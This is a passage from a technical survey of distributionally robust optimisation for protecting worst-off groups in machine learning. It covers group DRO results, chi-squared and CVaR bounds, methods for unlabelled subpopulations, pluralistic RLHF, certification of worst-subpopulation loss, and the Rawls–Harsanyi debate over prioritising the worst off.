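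Sagawa and colleagues showed this with three datasets in which a clue that usually gives the right answer misleads for some groups. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives accuracy for the worst-off group on new examples.

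| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, trained until it fits the data | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, trained until it fits the data | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Stopping training early is a form of regularisation, which is any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image tasks but did not help on MultiNLI. Under average-loss training, regularisation made performance worse for the smallest groups, because a network that can't fit every example fails on the rare ones. Combined with group DRO, regularisation greatly raised worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

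Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement from group DRO without stronger regularisation. Their own figures for Waterbirds show a gain of 17 points, so "little improvement" would be more accurate.

Fixed weights did worse than the adversary's changing ones. When the researchers tuned each method separately, weighting groups by the inverse of their size gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, below even average-loss training, because it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of others.

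*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why the timing matters. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Under average-loss training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the two rare ones. With reweighting, it improved on all four together and reached balanced results by step 70. In the simplified network used for their mathematical analysis, both methods eventually reach the same predictions. Reweighting changes the order in which the network learns, so its benefit disappears if training continues to the end.

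Another approach is to keep a trained network and retrain only its last layer, which has few enough parameters that it usually can't fit all the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work here, but that the usual choice is too weak. If a rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual method gives its examples four times the weight of the others. For squared loss and bell-shaped data, the best weight also depends on δ, the number of parameters per training example:

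4 + 3 × δ/(0.4 − δ).

With one parameter for every five examples, the best weight is 7. As δ approaches 0.4, the weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight can equalise the errors of the two classes.

Tests from 2026 support regularisation but suggest that newer methods often improve on group DRO. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applied a method related to group DRO to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and got the best results with strong regularisation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO improved the average of the group accuracies on most datasets, but two newer correction methods usually improved it more. On one artificial dataset, group DRO corrected about half of the errors on minority examples but made the network less accurate on the majority.

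### Language models and groups that disagree

Everyone agrees on the right answer in these image tasks, but different groups can want different answers from a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that get a high reward. A single reward model weights each group's preferences in proportion to how much data the group supplies.

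Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MaxMin-RLHF*, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the reward model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than chance for the minority.

Their alternative learns a reward model for each group and, at each step, trains the language model to increase the reward of the group whose expected reward is currently lowest. The majority preferred the new model's answers to the original model's 57.5% of the time, and the minority did so 60.0% of the time. After training with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. Much of the minority's loss came from the imbalance in the data, since its figure was 52.0% with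 a single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group. The test used only 50 prompts, so the small gain for the majority is weak evidence of an improvement.

The groups' rewards are not directly comparable, because the standard model of choice used here depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to every reward in one group's model leaves all its predictions the same but can change which group appears to be worst off. A max-min method therefore needs a way to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, which people's choices do not provide.

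*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) drops the reward model and applies the adversary's weights directly to the loss on each group's choices. According to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), the method also adjusts the weights for group size so that small groups are not disadvantaged. These losses are easier to compare than rewards, but a group with inconsistent preferences will have a high loss under any model, as the noisy minority did above.

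*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared several ways of combining groups' preferences, using the small language model Gemma-2B-it and an international opinion survey. The results were fairest when each group's weight depended on how well the model had served that group so far.

Researchers also use group DRO when the groups are not made up of people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty, so that training does not concentrate on easy ones. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) uses it to search for standing instructions that make a language model answer equally well however people phrase a question. There is less evidence of everyday commercial use. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement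 Learning For Economics* (2026), some of the work linking RLHF to rules such as max-min is not yet settled practice.

A service that knows which groups a user belongs to can avoid some of the conflict between groups by giving them different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains one model that responds to a user's group memberships, even when the groups overlap. Its guarantee compares each group's welfare with what the best fixed mix of answers for that group would provide. This is stronger than a min-max guarantee, which allows an easy-to-serve group to do nearly as badly as the hardest-to-serve group.

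In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed mix would have given the worst-served group 8% more welfare than the method did. The gap was 28% for a method that ignored groups. The amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so serving very small groups well still takes a lot of data.

People who know how a developer will use their preferences may also misreport them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one person among k who misreports strategically can pull a model trained with existing RLHF methods well away from what the group wants. It also proves that any method that removes the incentive to misreport must, in the worst case, perform k times worse than the best possible model. A min-max rule seems especially exposed to misreporting, because it gives the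 most weight to the group that appears worst off.

### Whether the worst-off group should come first

Nothing so far explains why a developer ought to minimise the worst-group loss. The argument that Hashimoto and colleagues draw from Rawls can be set out in four steps:

1. Accuracy is a good that a developer distributes among groups.
2. A distribution is fair if people would agree to it without knowing which group they belonged to.
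3. People in that position would choose to make the worst outcome as good as possible.
4. So the fair model is the one with the lowest worst-group loss.

The first step departs from Rawls, who applied the difference principle to a society's basic institutions and to people's prospects over a whole life. The group with the highest loss on one product may be well off. If a speech recogniser is least accurate on the accent of wealthy foreign professionals, min-max training favours them over poorer speakers whose speech it transcribes slightly more accurately. The argument is stronger for systems that affect basic prospects, such as those that allocate credit or medical care, and for groups who are disadvantaged in other ways too.

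The economist John Harsanyi disputed the third step. He argued that people who don't know who they will be should assume they are equally likely to be anyone, and then choose whatever is best on average. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome must be extremely averse to risk, because they ignore how likely that outcome is.

The worked example shows how extreme this can be. Suppose the minority is one person in a thousand. Average-loss training gives that person a loss of about 4 and everyone else a loss of almost zero, while the min-max model gives everyone a loss of 1. To prefer the min-max model, a person who didn't know their group would have to accept a guaranteed loss of 1 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 4.

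Harsanyi also had a more formal argument, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises. He assumed that both individuals' and society's preferences between risky prospects meet the usual conditions for rational choice, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Social welfare must then be the sum of individual utilities. This does not quite justify average-loss training, since utility need not fall linearly with loss. If a loss of 4 is a hundred times as bad for a person as a loss of 1, the sum of utilities gives the minority much more weight than the average loss does.

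Rawls's defenders reply that the choice in step 3 is unlike an ordinary gamble. People behind the veil of ignorance have no grounds for assigning probabilities, they choose once and for life, and the worst outcomes may be ones that nobody could accept. It therefore makes sense to secure a decent minimum first. Harsanyi answered that people with no information should treat all positions as equally likely. The defenders' reply is also less convincing for a product that people can stop using and whose developer knows roughly how large each group is.

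Rawls also defended the difference principle on the grounds that it is stable. As Hashimoto and colleagues report his argument, the principle lasts because minorities consent to it and try to maintain it. This kind of stability depends on people's sense of justice, unlike the mathematical stability of a retraining loop. The argument as reported also leaves out the majority, which might withdraw its consent, since the min-max model multiplies its loss by 25 in the 90/10 example. Rawls thought the better-off would accept the principle because they benefit from everyone's cooperation, but users of an app may not feel that way.

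A middle position, which philosophers call the priority view, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that the size of the benefit and the number of people still count. One way to apply it is to square each group's loss before averaging. In the 90/10 example this gives θ ≈ −0.35, with a loss of 0.42 for the majority and 1.82 for the minority. Raising the losses to a higher power brings the model closer to the min-max choice. The priority view avoids making many people much worse off for a tiny gain to a few, but somebody has to choose the power, and there is no obvious right choice.

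The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a different objection, against people who value equality for its own sake. If equality is good in itself, then a change that harms the better-off and helps nobody is an improvement in at least one respect, which many people find absurd. The bicycle and arrest data illustrate this levelling-down objection well, since equalising errors there only raised them. The objection does not apply to the priority view, under which such a change is not good in any respect. It also does not apply to the min-max objective, provided that the developer also requires Pareto efficiency. Without that requirement, min-max training does not rule out levelling down, because raising a better-off group's loss to the level of the worst leaves the objective unchanged.

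Defenders of equality can answer that they never claimed levelling down was better overall, only that it is better in one respect, which other considerations usually outweigh. They can also point to cases where a person's position relative to others does harm. If two groups compete for the same jobs and a screening model judges one of them much more accurately, that group's strong candidates will be easier to recognise. They will then win places from equally strong candidates in the other group. Making the model less accurate for the first group would benefit the second, so it would not be levelling down. Errors in a forecast of bicycle hire for one group do not benefit another in this way.

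## Minimising the worst subpopulation's loss when the groups are unknown

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and developers often have none. Sometimes the law restricts collecting them. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) notes that American lenders may not ask applicants about their race, religion or sex, except in cases such as testing their own compliance with fair-lending rules. At other times, nobody knows in advance which groups to record. Gourabathina and colleagues cite examples from drug response, medical imaging and public health in which researchers identified a vulnerable group only after the fact.

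Training on incomplete group labels can do harm. Suppose 85% of people are at −1 on a line, 10% are at +1 and 5% are at −2, and the loss is again the squared distance from a single prediction θ. In the developer's records, the people at +1 are one group and everyone else, including the people at −2, is another.

| Training method | θ | Loss at −1 | Loss at +1 | Loss at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −0.85 | 0.02 | 3.42 | 1.32 |
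| Min-max over the two recorded groups | −0.04 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 3.84 |
| Min-max over all three groups | −0.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Min-max training on the recorded groups nearly triples the hidden group's loss, raising it above the worst group loss under average-loss training. Gourabathina and colleagues prove more generally that, under their conditions, there is always some group whose omission from the min-max objective either leaves it no better off than average-loss training would or allows a solution that raises its loss.

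The alternative is to protect every subpopulation, named or not, that makes up at least a fraction α of the population. In the example, the developer could minimise the average loss of the worst-off 5% of people. The highest loss is always at −2 or +1, and each of these positions has at least 5% of the population, so this average equals the higher of the two losses. Minimising it gives θ = −0.5, the min-max choice over all three groups, without using group labels.

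### From a group's share to a bound on its loss

If a group makes up 10% of users, a kind of request can be at most ten times as common in the group as among users overall, even if nobody outside the group makes it. The bounds that developers use in training follow from this fact in four steps.

1. Let L be the density ratio, meaning how many times more common an example is in the group than in the population. For a group with share α, L is never more than 1/α, and its average over the population is 1.
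2. The group's loss is the population average of L × loss. Among all weights between 0 and 1/α that average 1, the highest weighted loss comes from putting 1/α on the worst α fraction of losses and 0 on the rest. The result is the average of the worst α fraction, called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). The group's loss therefore cannot exceed the CVaR at α.
3. The chi-squared divergence measures how far a distribution is from the population by the average of (L − 1)², which equals the average of L² minus 1. Since L is at most 1/α, L² is at most L/α, so its average is at most 1/α. Every distribution allowed in step 2 therefore lies within a chi-squared ball of radius 1/α − 1, and the worst case over that ball is at least the CVaR.
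4. If α is at most one half, 1/α − 1 is at least 1, so squaring it cannot make it smaller. The ball of radius (1/α − 1)² therefore contains the ball in step 3.

Writing W(r) for the highest expected loss over the chi-squared ball of radius r, the result is

group loss ≤ CVaR at α ≤ W(1/α − 1) ≤ W((1/α − 1)²).

Hashimoto and colleagues use the largest of these bounds, which has the larger radius. Their radius is larger because their proof replaces (L − 1)² by its largest possible value for every example, although L cannot be that large everywhere and still average 1. The smaller radius comes from the short calculation in step 3, not from their paper. For a group with a 10% share, the smaller radius is 9 and theirs is 81. *Contextures* (2025) proves that the worst-group loss is at most the CVaR, which is at most the chi-squared worst case, and also uses the larger radius.

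The choice of radius can matter a great deal. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then the chi-squared worst case, W(r), is at most the average loss plus √r standard deviations, and equals that bound if the calculation requires no negative weights. *DARC* (2026) proves the corresponding formula for ratings, where the worst case is a low average. The table shows the resulting bounds on the loss of any group with a share of at least 10%.

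| Bound | Overall error rate of 1% | Overall error rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Chi-squared, radius 9 | 31% | 70% |
| Chi-squared, radius 81 | 91% | 100% |

The CVaR is the lowest possible bound given only the losses and the share, because all the errors might fall on one group. With an overall error rate of 1%, a group with a 10% share would then have an error rate of 10%. The radius of 81 allows far more extreme distributions than any such group could have. But in the three-position example, all of these bounds are equal at α = 5%, because everyone at the same position has the same loss.

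### Training on losses above a threshold

A developer cannot search through every distribution in a ball at each step of training. A standard result in optimisation, called duality, replaces the search with a choice of one number, a threshold η:

- CVaR at α = the minimum over η of η + (1/α) × E[(loss − η)₊];
- W(r) = the minimum over η of η + √(1 + r) × √E[(loss − η)₊²].

Here E is the average over the population, and (x)₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. In both formulas, losses below the threshold add nothing to the average. CVaR averages the excess above the threshold, while the chi-squared version averages the squared excess, which gives extra weight to the highest losses.

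Hashimoto and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as the average of (L − 1)², which is also the definition used here. But they take their dual from Duchi and Namkoong (2018), *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which puts a factor of one half in front of that average. With α = 10% and a radius of 81, the multiplier √(1 + r) should be 9.1, but Hashimoto and colleagues' formula, √(1 + 2r), gives 12.8. The bound still holds, since a larger multiplier only raises it, but it is looser than necessary. With the smaller radius of 9, √(1 + r) is 3.2.

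Any threshold gives a valid bound, not only the best one. For a group with share α:

1. The group's loss equals η plus the group's average of (loss − η), which is at most η plus its average of (loss − η)₊.
2. An average is never more than the square root of the average square, so the loss is at most η plus the root of the group's average of (loss − η)₊².
3. The group's average of any non-negative quantity is at most 1/α times the population's average. The loss is therefore at most η + √(1/α) × √E[(loss − η)₊²].

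None of these steps depends on how the developer chose η. The last line is also the chi-squared bound at radius r = 1/α − 1, since √(1 + r) = √(1/α).

Hashimoto and colleagues can therefore tune the threshold η. They fix a value, train the model to minimise the average of (loss − η)₊², compute the bound and repeat with other values, keeping the model with the lowest bound. If the loss is convex, the bound is a convex function of η, and a simple search finds the best threshold. A poor threshold leads to a worse model and a looser bound, but the bound still holds as long as the averages are taken over the true population.

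The method requires little change to ordinary training. At each step, it weights each example in proportion to how far its loss exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, an example with a loss of 3 has twice the weight of one with a loss of 2, and an example with a loss of 0.9 has none. A network that fits all its training examples has no losses above a positive threshold, so the overfitting problem that limited group DRO applies here too.

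Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the effect with two groups at −1 and +1, absolute loss and a minority share of 10%. Average-loss training returns roughly −1, the majority's position. The chi-squared method returns a value close to the min-max choice of 0, without using group labels.

Duchi and Namkoong tested the chi-squared method on images of digits. Most of the 60,000 training images were handwritten, and a small share were typewritten. The training data did not mark which were which. They used a radius of 50 with the halved definition, which is equivalent to 100 without it. By step 3, this radius covers every subpopulation of at least about 1%. The table shows error rates on new typewritten digits.

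| Typewritten share of training data | Average loss | Chi-squared DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% | 16.8% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

The error rate on handwritten digits stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.2 points. Errors fell much more on some typewritten digits than on others. When typewritten digits made up 1% of the training data, the error rate on 9 fell from 10.7% to 5.8%, while the rate on 6 stayed at 8.0%. With no typewritten digits in the training data, the error rate on 6 rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. DRO can only give more weight to examples in the data, so it offers little help to a group that is absent from it.

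Duchi and Namkoong also tested DRO on naming a dog's breed from a photograph, with 120 breeds and five guesses allowed. Accuracy on the hardest breed rose from 3% to 17%, and overall accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. A method that gives up average performance to help the worst cases should not raise the average. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO also acted as regularisation, so this experiment is weaker evidence that focusing on hard cases caused the improvement.

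### How much data a small α requires

The protection requires α to be no larger than the smallest group's share. If the developer in the three-position example chose α = 15%, minimising the CVaR would give θ = 0 and a loss of 4 for the hidden group, worse than under average-loss training. A smaller α is safer in this respect. Duchi and Namkoong prove that when groups have different centres but the same bell-shaped noise, the estimate that minimises CVaR moves from the population mean at α = 1 towards the min-max point as α approaches 0.

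But a smaller α requires more data, because the CVaR depends only on the worst α fraction of losses. With 1,000 examples and α = 5%, only about 50 of them determine the estimate. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which uses CVaR to limit changes in an AI agent's performance, gives an estimation error of about 1/√(nα) for n examples with losses between 0 and 1. The paper also proves that no method can avoid this dependence on α in the worst case. Protecting subpopulations of 5% can therefore require about 20 times as much data as estimating the average loss equally well.

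Duchi and Namkoong analyse how quickly the error shrinks with the number of samples n for a family of divergences with a power k. The chi-squared divergence has k = 2, and lower powers allow more extreme distributions. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/m), where m is the larger of 2 and k/(k − 1), and they prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data for chi-squared, which has the usual 1/√n rate, and eight times as much for k = 1.5. Their upper bound on the error also grows in proportion to 1 + r, where r is the radius. This factor is 10 at a radius of 9 and 82 at a radius of 81, which is another reason not to use a larger radius than necessary.

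### Subpopulations defined by chosen attributes

Protecting every possible subpopulation includes protecting sets of people who have nothing in common except that the model happened to err on them. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of making an error on anyone, whatever their characteristics. The CVaR at 10% is still 50%, because everyone on whom the model erred falls in the worst-off tenth and makes up half of it. A method that minimises CVaR therefore gives much of its weight to random errors, which no model could remove.

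Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, avoid this by defining subpopulations only through attributes the developer chooses, such as location or age. They replace each person's loss with the expected loss of people with the same attributes, then take the CVaR of those expected losses. In the example of pure bad luck, everyone's expected loss is 5%, so the CVaR is also 5%. This bound is never higher than the ordinary CVaR, and it still holds for every group of size α that differs from the rest of the population only in how common each combination of attributes is.

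A developer cannot observe expected losses directly. If several annotators label the same item, the developer can average their labels, but a loan applicant repays or defaults only once. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that expected loss is smooth, meaning that two people's expected losses differ by at most a constant times the distance between their attributes. One person's observed loss is then evidence about the expected loss of people with similar attributes.

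In training, the method can move excess loss from one example to another, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. An isolated high loss has little influence because it can be spread over nearby low-loss examples with little penalty. A cluster of high losses keeps its weight because it has no low-loss neighbours to spread to. If the smoothness constant is zero, moving losses incurs no penalty and the method reduces to average-loss training. If the constant is infinite, no loss moves and the method becomes ordinary DRO. Duchi and colleagues choose a value in between by testing on held-out data.

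But the method requires a lot of computation because it needs a variable for every pair of training examples, or 100 million variables for 10,000 examples. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, note that each training step involves solving a problem of this size, and that the approach does not scale to deep networks that can overfit their training data. They study the easier task of estimating the worst subpopulation's loss for a model that has already been trained.

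The guarantee also improves slowly with more data. In the version that worked best in the experiments, the error in the theorem shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of attributes. With nine attributes, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. However, the computed value becomes a valid upper bound faster, with an error of about n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. In simulations with 50 attributes, the method still did better on the worst 5% than both average-loss training and ordinary DRO once it had more than 1,000 examples.

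Duchi and colleagues also tested the method on COMPAS, the American arrest records. They set α to 40%, split the test data in two by each of seven characteristics, and measured the error rate of the worse-off group in each split. Average-loss training gave error rates between 37.5% and 44.6%. Ordinary chi-squared DRO raised these rates by 4 to 11 percentage points. With the better of two smoothness constants, the attribute-based method lowered the average-loss rates by 1.1 to 2.6 points in six splits. It made no clear difference in the seventh, between young people and others, although this split had the highest error rate under average-loss training. Duchi and colleagues write that the gain was largest for age, but their figures do not support this.

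The method can miss a group that differs in ways the attributes do not capture. Suppose the only attribute is the type of crime, but reoffending also depends on income, which varies by race. The model may then do worse for one racial group than for other people with the same type of crime, and the average loss for that type will not show the difference. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to allow for hidden differences in expected loss up to a limit set by the developer. Raising the limit brings the method closer to ordinary DRO, so the developer must judge how much of the error might be due to hidden differences rather than chance.

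### Adversarial reweighting

Lahoti and colleagues also try to avoid focusing on random errors, but they use a second model instead of a measure of distance. As in group DRO, a learner trains against an adversary that sets the weights. But here the adversary is the second model, which takes each example's features and correct label and outputs a weight. Every weight is at least 1, so every example still counts in training.

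Lahoti and colleagues deliberately use a simple adversary, and a linear model worked best on their small datasets. They call errors that such a model can find "computationally identifiable". A linear adversary can raise the weight of a broad region, such as people with low incomes and a positive label, but cannot single out scattered individuals. A more flexible adversary can find smaller groups but is more likely to fit outliers, much as a larger smoothness constant brings the attribute-based method closer to ordinary DRO.

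They compared the methods on records of income (Adult), law school admissions (LSAC) and arrests (COMPAS). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table gives the AUC of the worst-off group among those defined by race, sex or both. For DRO, it gives the better result from two ways of tuning the threshold.

| Dataset | Average loss | DRO | Adversarial reweighting |
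|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting did better than DRO on all three datasets, and better than average-loss training on Adult and LSAC. On those two, it also did better than weighting known groups by the inverse of their size, and it raised the overall AUC by about a percentage point. The gains are modest, and on COMPAS the worst-off group's AUC was 1.6 points lower than under average-loss training. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that this is because the COMPAS labels are noisy and because a simple model could predict race from the other data with only 61% accuracy, compared with 90% for Adult and 94% for LSAC. These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing the most common race would be right.

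To test the effect of noise, they randomly flipped some of the labels in Adult and set DRO's α to 20%. DRO and adversarial reweighting performed about equally well until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, when DRO's performance fell sharply. Wrong labels made both methods perform worse, because neither distinguishes the model's mistakes from mistakes in the data.

Adversarial reweighting does not provide an upper bound on any group's loss. A restricted adversary may miss the worst subpopulation, so the highest loss it finds can be lower than that subpopulation's loss. Duchi and colleagues had the same problem when they tried restricting the weights to smooth functions, which is partly why they minimise an upper bound instead. Lahoti and colleagues also acknowledge that their method guarantees nothing for a group if the features and labels carry no information about it.

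### Recent methods and the labels they still need

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 estimate the missing groups and then treat them as known. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains a model to divide people into groups, along with a separate classifier for each group. It proves that the gap between its result and what true group labels would allow depends on how much the learned groups differ from the real ones, which a developer cannot measure without demographic data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts large pre-trained models for data in tables. It assigns each example to an estimated group and then applies group DRO, with a larger adjustment for smaller groups. Gourabathina and colleagues limit how a network's last layer can change when it adapts to new data, to protect unlabelled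 groups without estimating them.

Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could protect unknown groups and resist bad data at the same time, since a set of corrupted examples can look just like a badly served minority. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) pursues both aims in models that predict the time until an event. It first shifts weight towards examples with low losses, within set limits, and then minimises the CVaR of the reweighted data. This reduces the influence of extreme errors, but if a small group has the highest losses, the first step can also reduce the weight on its members.

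Many tests of methods for unlabelled groups still use group labels to choose the final model. Developers usually train several versions of a model, and which one they choose can affect the worst-off group as much as the training does. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose the final version of every model by its worst-group accuracy, even for methods that train without group labels. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it overstates how well they would work for a developer with no group labels at all. Lahoti and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing all settings for their method by overall AUC. *ProME* (2026) likewise aims to train and choose a model without group labels for the training data.

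Duchi and Namkoong suggest two ways to choose the settings. One is to sort the training data by outcome into five equal parts, hold out a fifth of each part, and choose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out part. The other is to collect a small sample from some group that the model is known to serve worse than average. In a simulation with a continuous range of groups, they used 100 examples from a group in the middle of the range. The settings that worked best for that group also gave good results for the rarest group, which did not appear in the training data, while reducing average performance only slightly. Neither approach guarantees good results for groups unlike those in the samples, but a developer who could never label a whole dataset may be able to label a hundred examples.

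## Certifying a bound on the worst subpopulation's loss

After training a model for the worst case, a developer can find out how badly it might still serve someone by computing a certificate, which is an upper bound on the loss of the worst-off group or subpopulation. For example, a lender might state with 95% confidence that no subpopulation of at least 10% of applicants has an expected error rate above 12%. The statement would cover subpopulations that differ from other applicants only in their mix of ages and regions, and would assume that future applicants come from the same population as the test data.

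### What a certificate covers

The lender's statement has four parts, and a reader needs all of them to know what it promises:

- the quantity it bounds, here the expected error rate;
- the subpopulations it covers, here those that make up at least 10% of applicants and differ only in age and region;
- the confidence level, here 95%, which means that the procedure gives a false bound for at most 5% of possible test samples;
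- the assumptions, here that the applicants do not change.

The statement could be true even if a group with a 3% share had an error rate of 30%, as long as the model did well enough on everyone else.

A certificate for the average guarantees even less for small groups. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tests a system that silences alarms in intensive care, with a limit of 5% on its overall rate of unsafe decisions. The system met the limit in all three runs. But about 6% of the evaluations had no usable pulse signal, and for these the rate exceeded 5% in two of the three runs, which did not violate the guarantee because it covered only the overall rate. Over all runs, the rate for these evaluations was 7.5% (16 of 213), compared with 2.9% (180 of 6,133) when every signal was present. The same alarms recur across runs, so these counts are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

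A certificate also differs from an audit that searches for a badly served group. If an auditor finds such a group and confirms its high loss on fresh data, the auditor has proved harm. Fresh data matter because an auditor who tests 100 well-served groups at the usual 5% level will find about five that look badly served by chance. If the search finds nothing, the auditor may have missed a badly served group, either because they never checked it or because it had too few examples to judge. Together, the two methods give a range for the worst-off subpopulation's loss. If a large enough group has a confirmed error rate of 9% and the certificate is 12%, the worst-off subpopulation's error rate lies between them.

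Certifying a small group is hard even when the model makes no mistakes on it. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on clinical decisions, gives the example of a subgroup with 42 test cases and no errors. For this group alone, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 6.9%, because a model with that true error rate would still have a 5% chance of making no errors in 42 cases. The paper makes many claims at once, so it allows each bound only about a 0.004% chance of being wrong, which raises the bound to 21.6%. Two other standard formulas give 34.8% and 62.0% for the same cases.

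The paper's procedure certifies each subgroup whose bound is below a chosen limit and makes no claim about the others. The overall certificate remains valid when a subgroup fails. A failed subgroup may have a high error rate or too little data, and more test cases would help show which.

### Estimating the loss of the worst-off fraction

Li and colleagues estimate the highest expected loss over all subpopulations of at least a chosen size α, defined by chosen attributes Z. This is the quantity that Duchi and colleagues minimise in their attribute-based training. The procedure has five steps:

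1. Choose Z and α. Z can include age, race, location or even a written description. To protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, for example, a hospital could set α to the share of the smallest such group.
2. Divide the test data into several parts and set one aside. On the others, fit a second model that predicts the first model's loss from Z.
3. Use the second model to predict the loss of each person in the part set aside, and average the highest α fraction of these predictions.
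4. Find the average difference between the actual and predicted losses of those same people, and add it to the result of step 3.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

Suppose the part set aside contains 1,000 people and α is 10%. The second model predicts an average loss of 0.40 for the 100 people with the highest predicted losses, but their actual losses average 0.46. The correction is therefore 0.06, which raises the estimate to 0.46. Together, steps 3 and 4 give roughly the actual average loss of the people with the highest predicted losses.

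The correction makes the estimate much less sensitive to errors in the second model, which now matter mainly when they put the wrong people in the worst-off tenth. Small errors misplace only people near the cut-off, whose expected losses are similar. If the predictions are wrong by a small amount e, the number of people misplaced is roughly proportional to e, and so is the difference in loss for each of them. The remaining error is therefore roughly proportional to e², so halving e divides it by about four.

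Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the final estimate has the usual error of about 1/√n for n examples, even if the second model's error shrinks only slightly faster than n^(−1/3). The developer can therefore compute a confidence interval and use its upper end as the certificate.

But the method resembles a systematic search for a badly served group, so its guarantee depends on how well the second model finds the worst-off people. No subpopulation of 10% can have a higher expected loss than the worst-off 10%, so a model that picks the wrong people tends to make the estimate too low. The confidence interval assumes that this error is negligible, and it is valid only for large samples. Li and colleagues also prove bounds for limited data, but these contain unspecified constants, so a developer cannot calculate a number from them.

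### The smallest size at which loss stays acceptable

A developer may find it easier to choose an acceptable loss than a subpopulation size. Li and colleagues therefore offer a second way to report the result, using α*, the smallest size for which the worst subpopulation's loss is still acceptable. If α* is 8%, every subpopulation larger than 8% of the population has an acceptable loss, so a smaller α* is better.

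In the earlier example with 90% of people at −1 and 10% at +1, suppose Z is a person's position and the highest acceptable loss is 1. Under average-loss training, the majority's loss is 0.04 and the minority's is 3.24. For α of at least 10%, the worst-off subpopulation contains the whole minority and some of the majority, and its average loss is 0.04 + 0.32/α. This equals 1 when α is one third, so α* is 33%. For the compromise at θ = −0.5, α* is 27%. At the min-max choice everyone has a loss of 1, so every subpopulation's loss is acceptable.

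This way of reporting does not show how badly the model serves anyone below α*. At θ = −0.5, the minority's loss is 2.25, more than twice the acceptable level. If its loss were higher and the majority's slightly lower, α* could stay the same.

Estimates become less reliable as α shrinks, for two reasons. First, the second model's errors may be concentrated among the worst-off people. Without the correction in step 4, an average prediction error of 0.01 across the population can change the result by up to 0.05 when α is 20% and by up to 0.20 when α is 5%. Li and colleagues estimate α* without that correction, so a second model that underestimates high losses can make α* look better than it is.

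Second, a small α magnifies chance variation in the test data, as with the ordinary CVaR. At an α of 5%, a difference between overall error rates of 1% and 1.5% becomes one between 20% and 30%.

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, either the estimate of α* is accurate to within a stated margin or the true α* is below a floor that the developer sets. Lowering the floor widens the margin, and they conjecture that no method can avoid this tradeoff.

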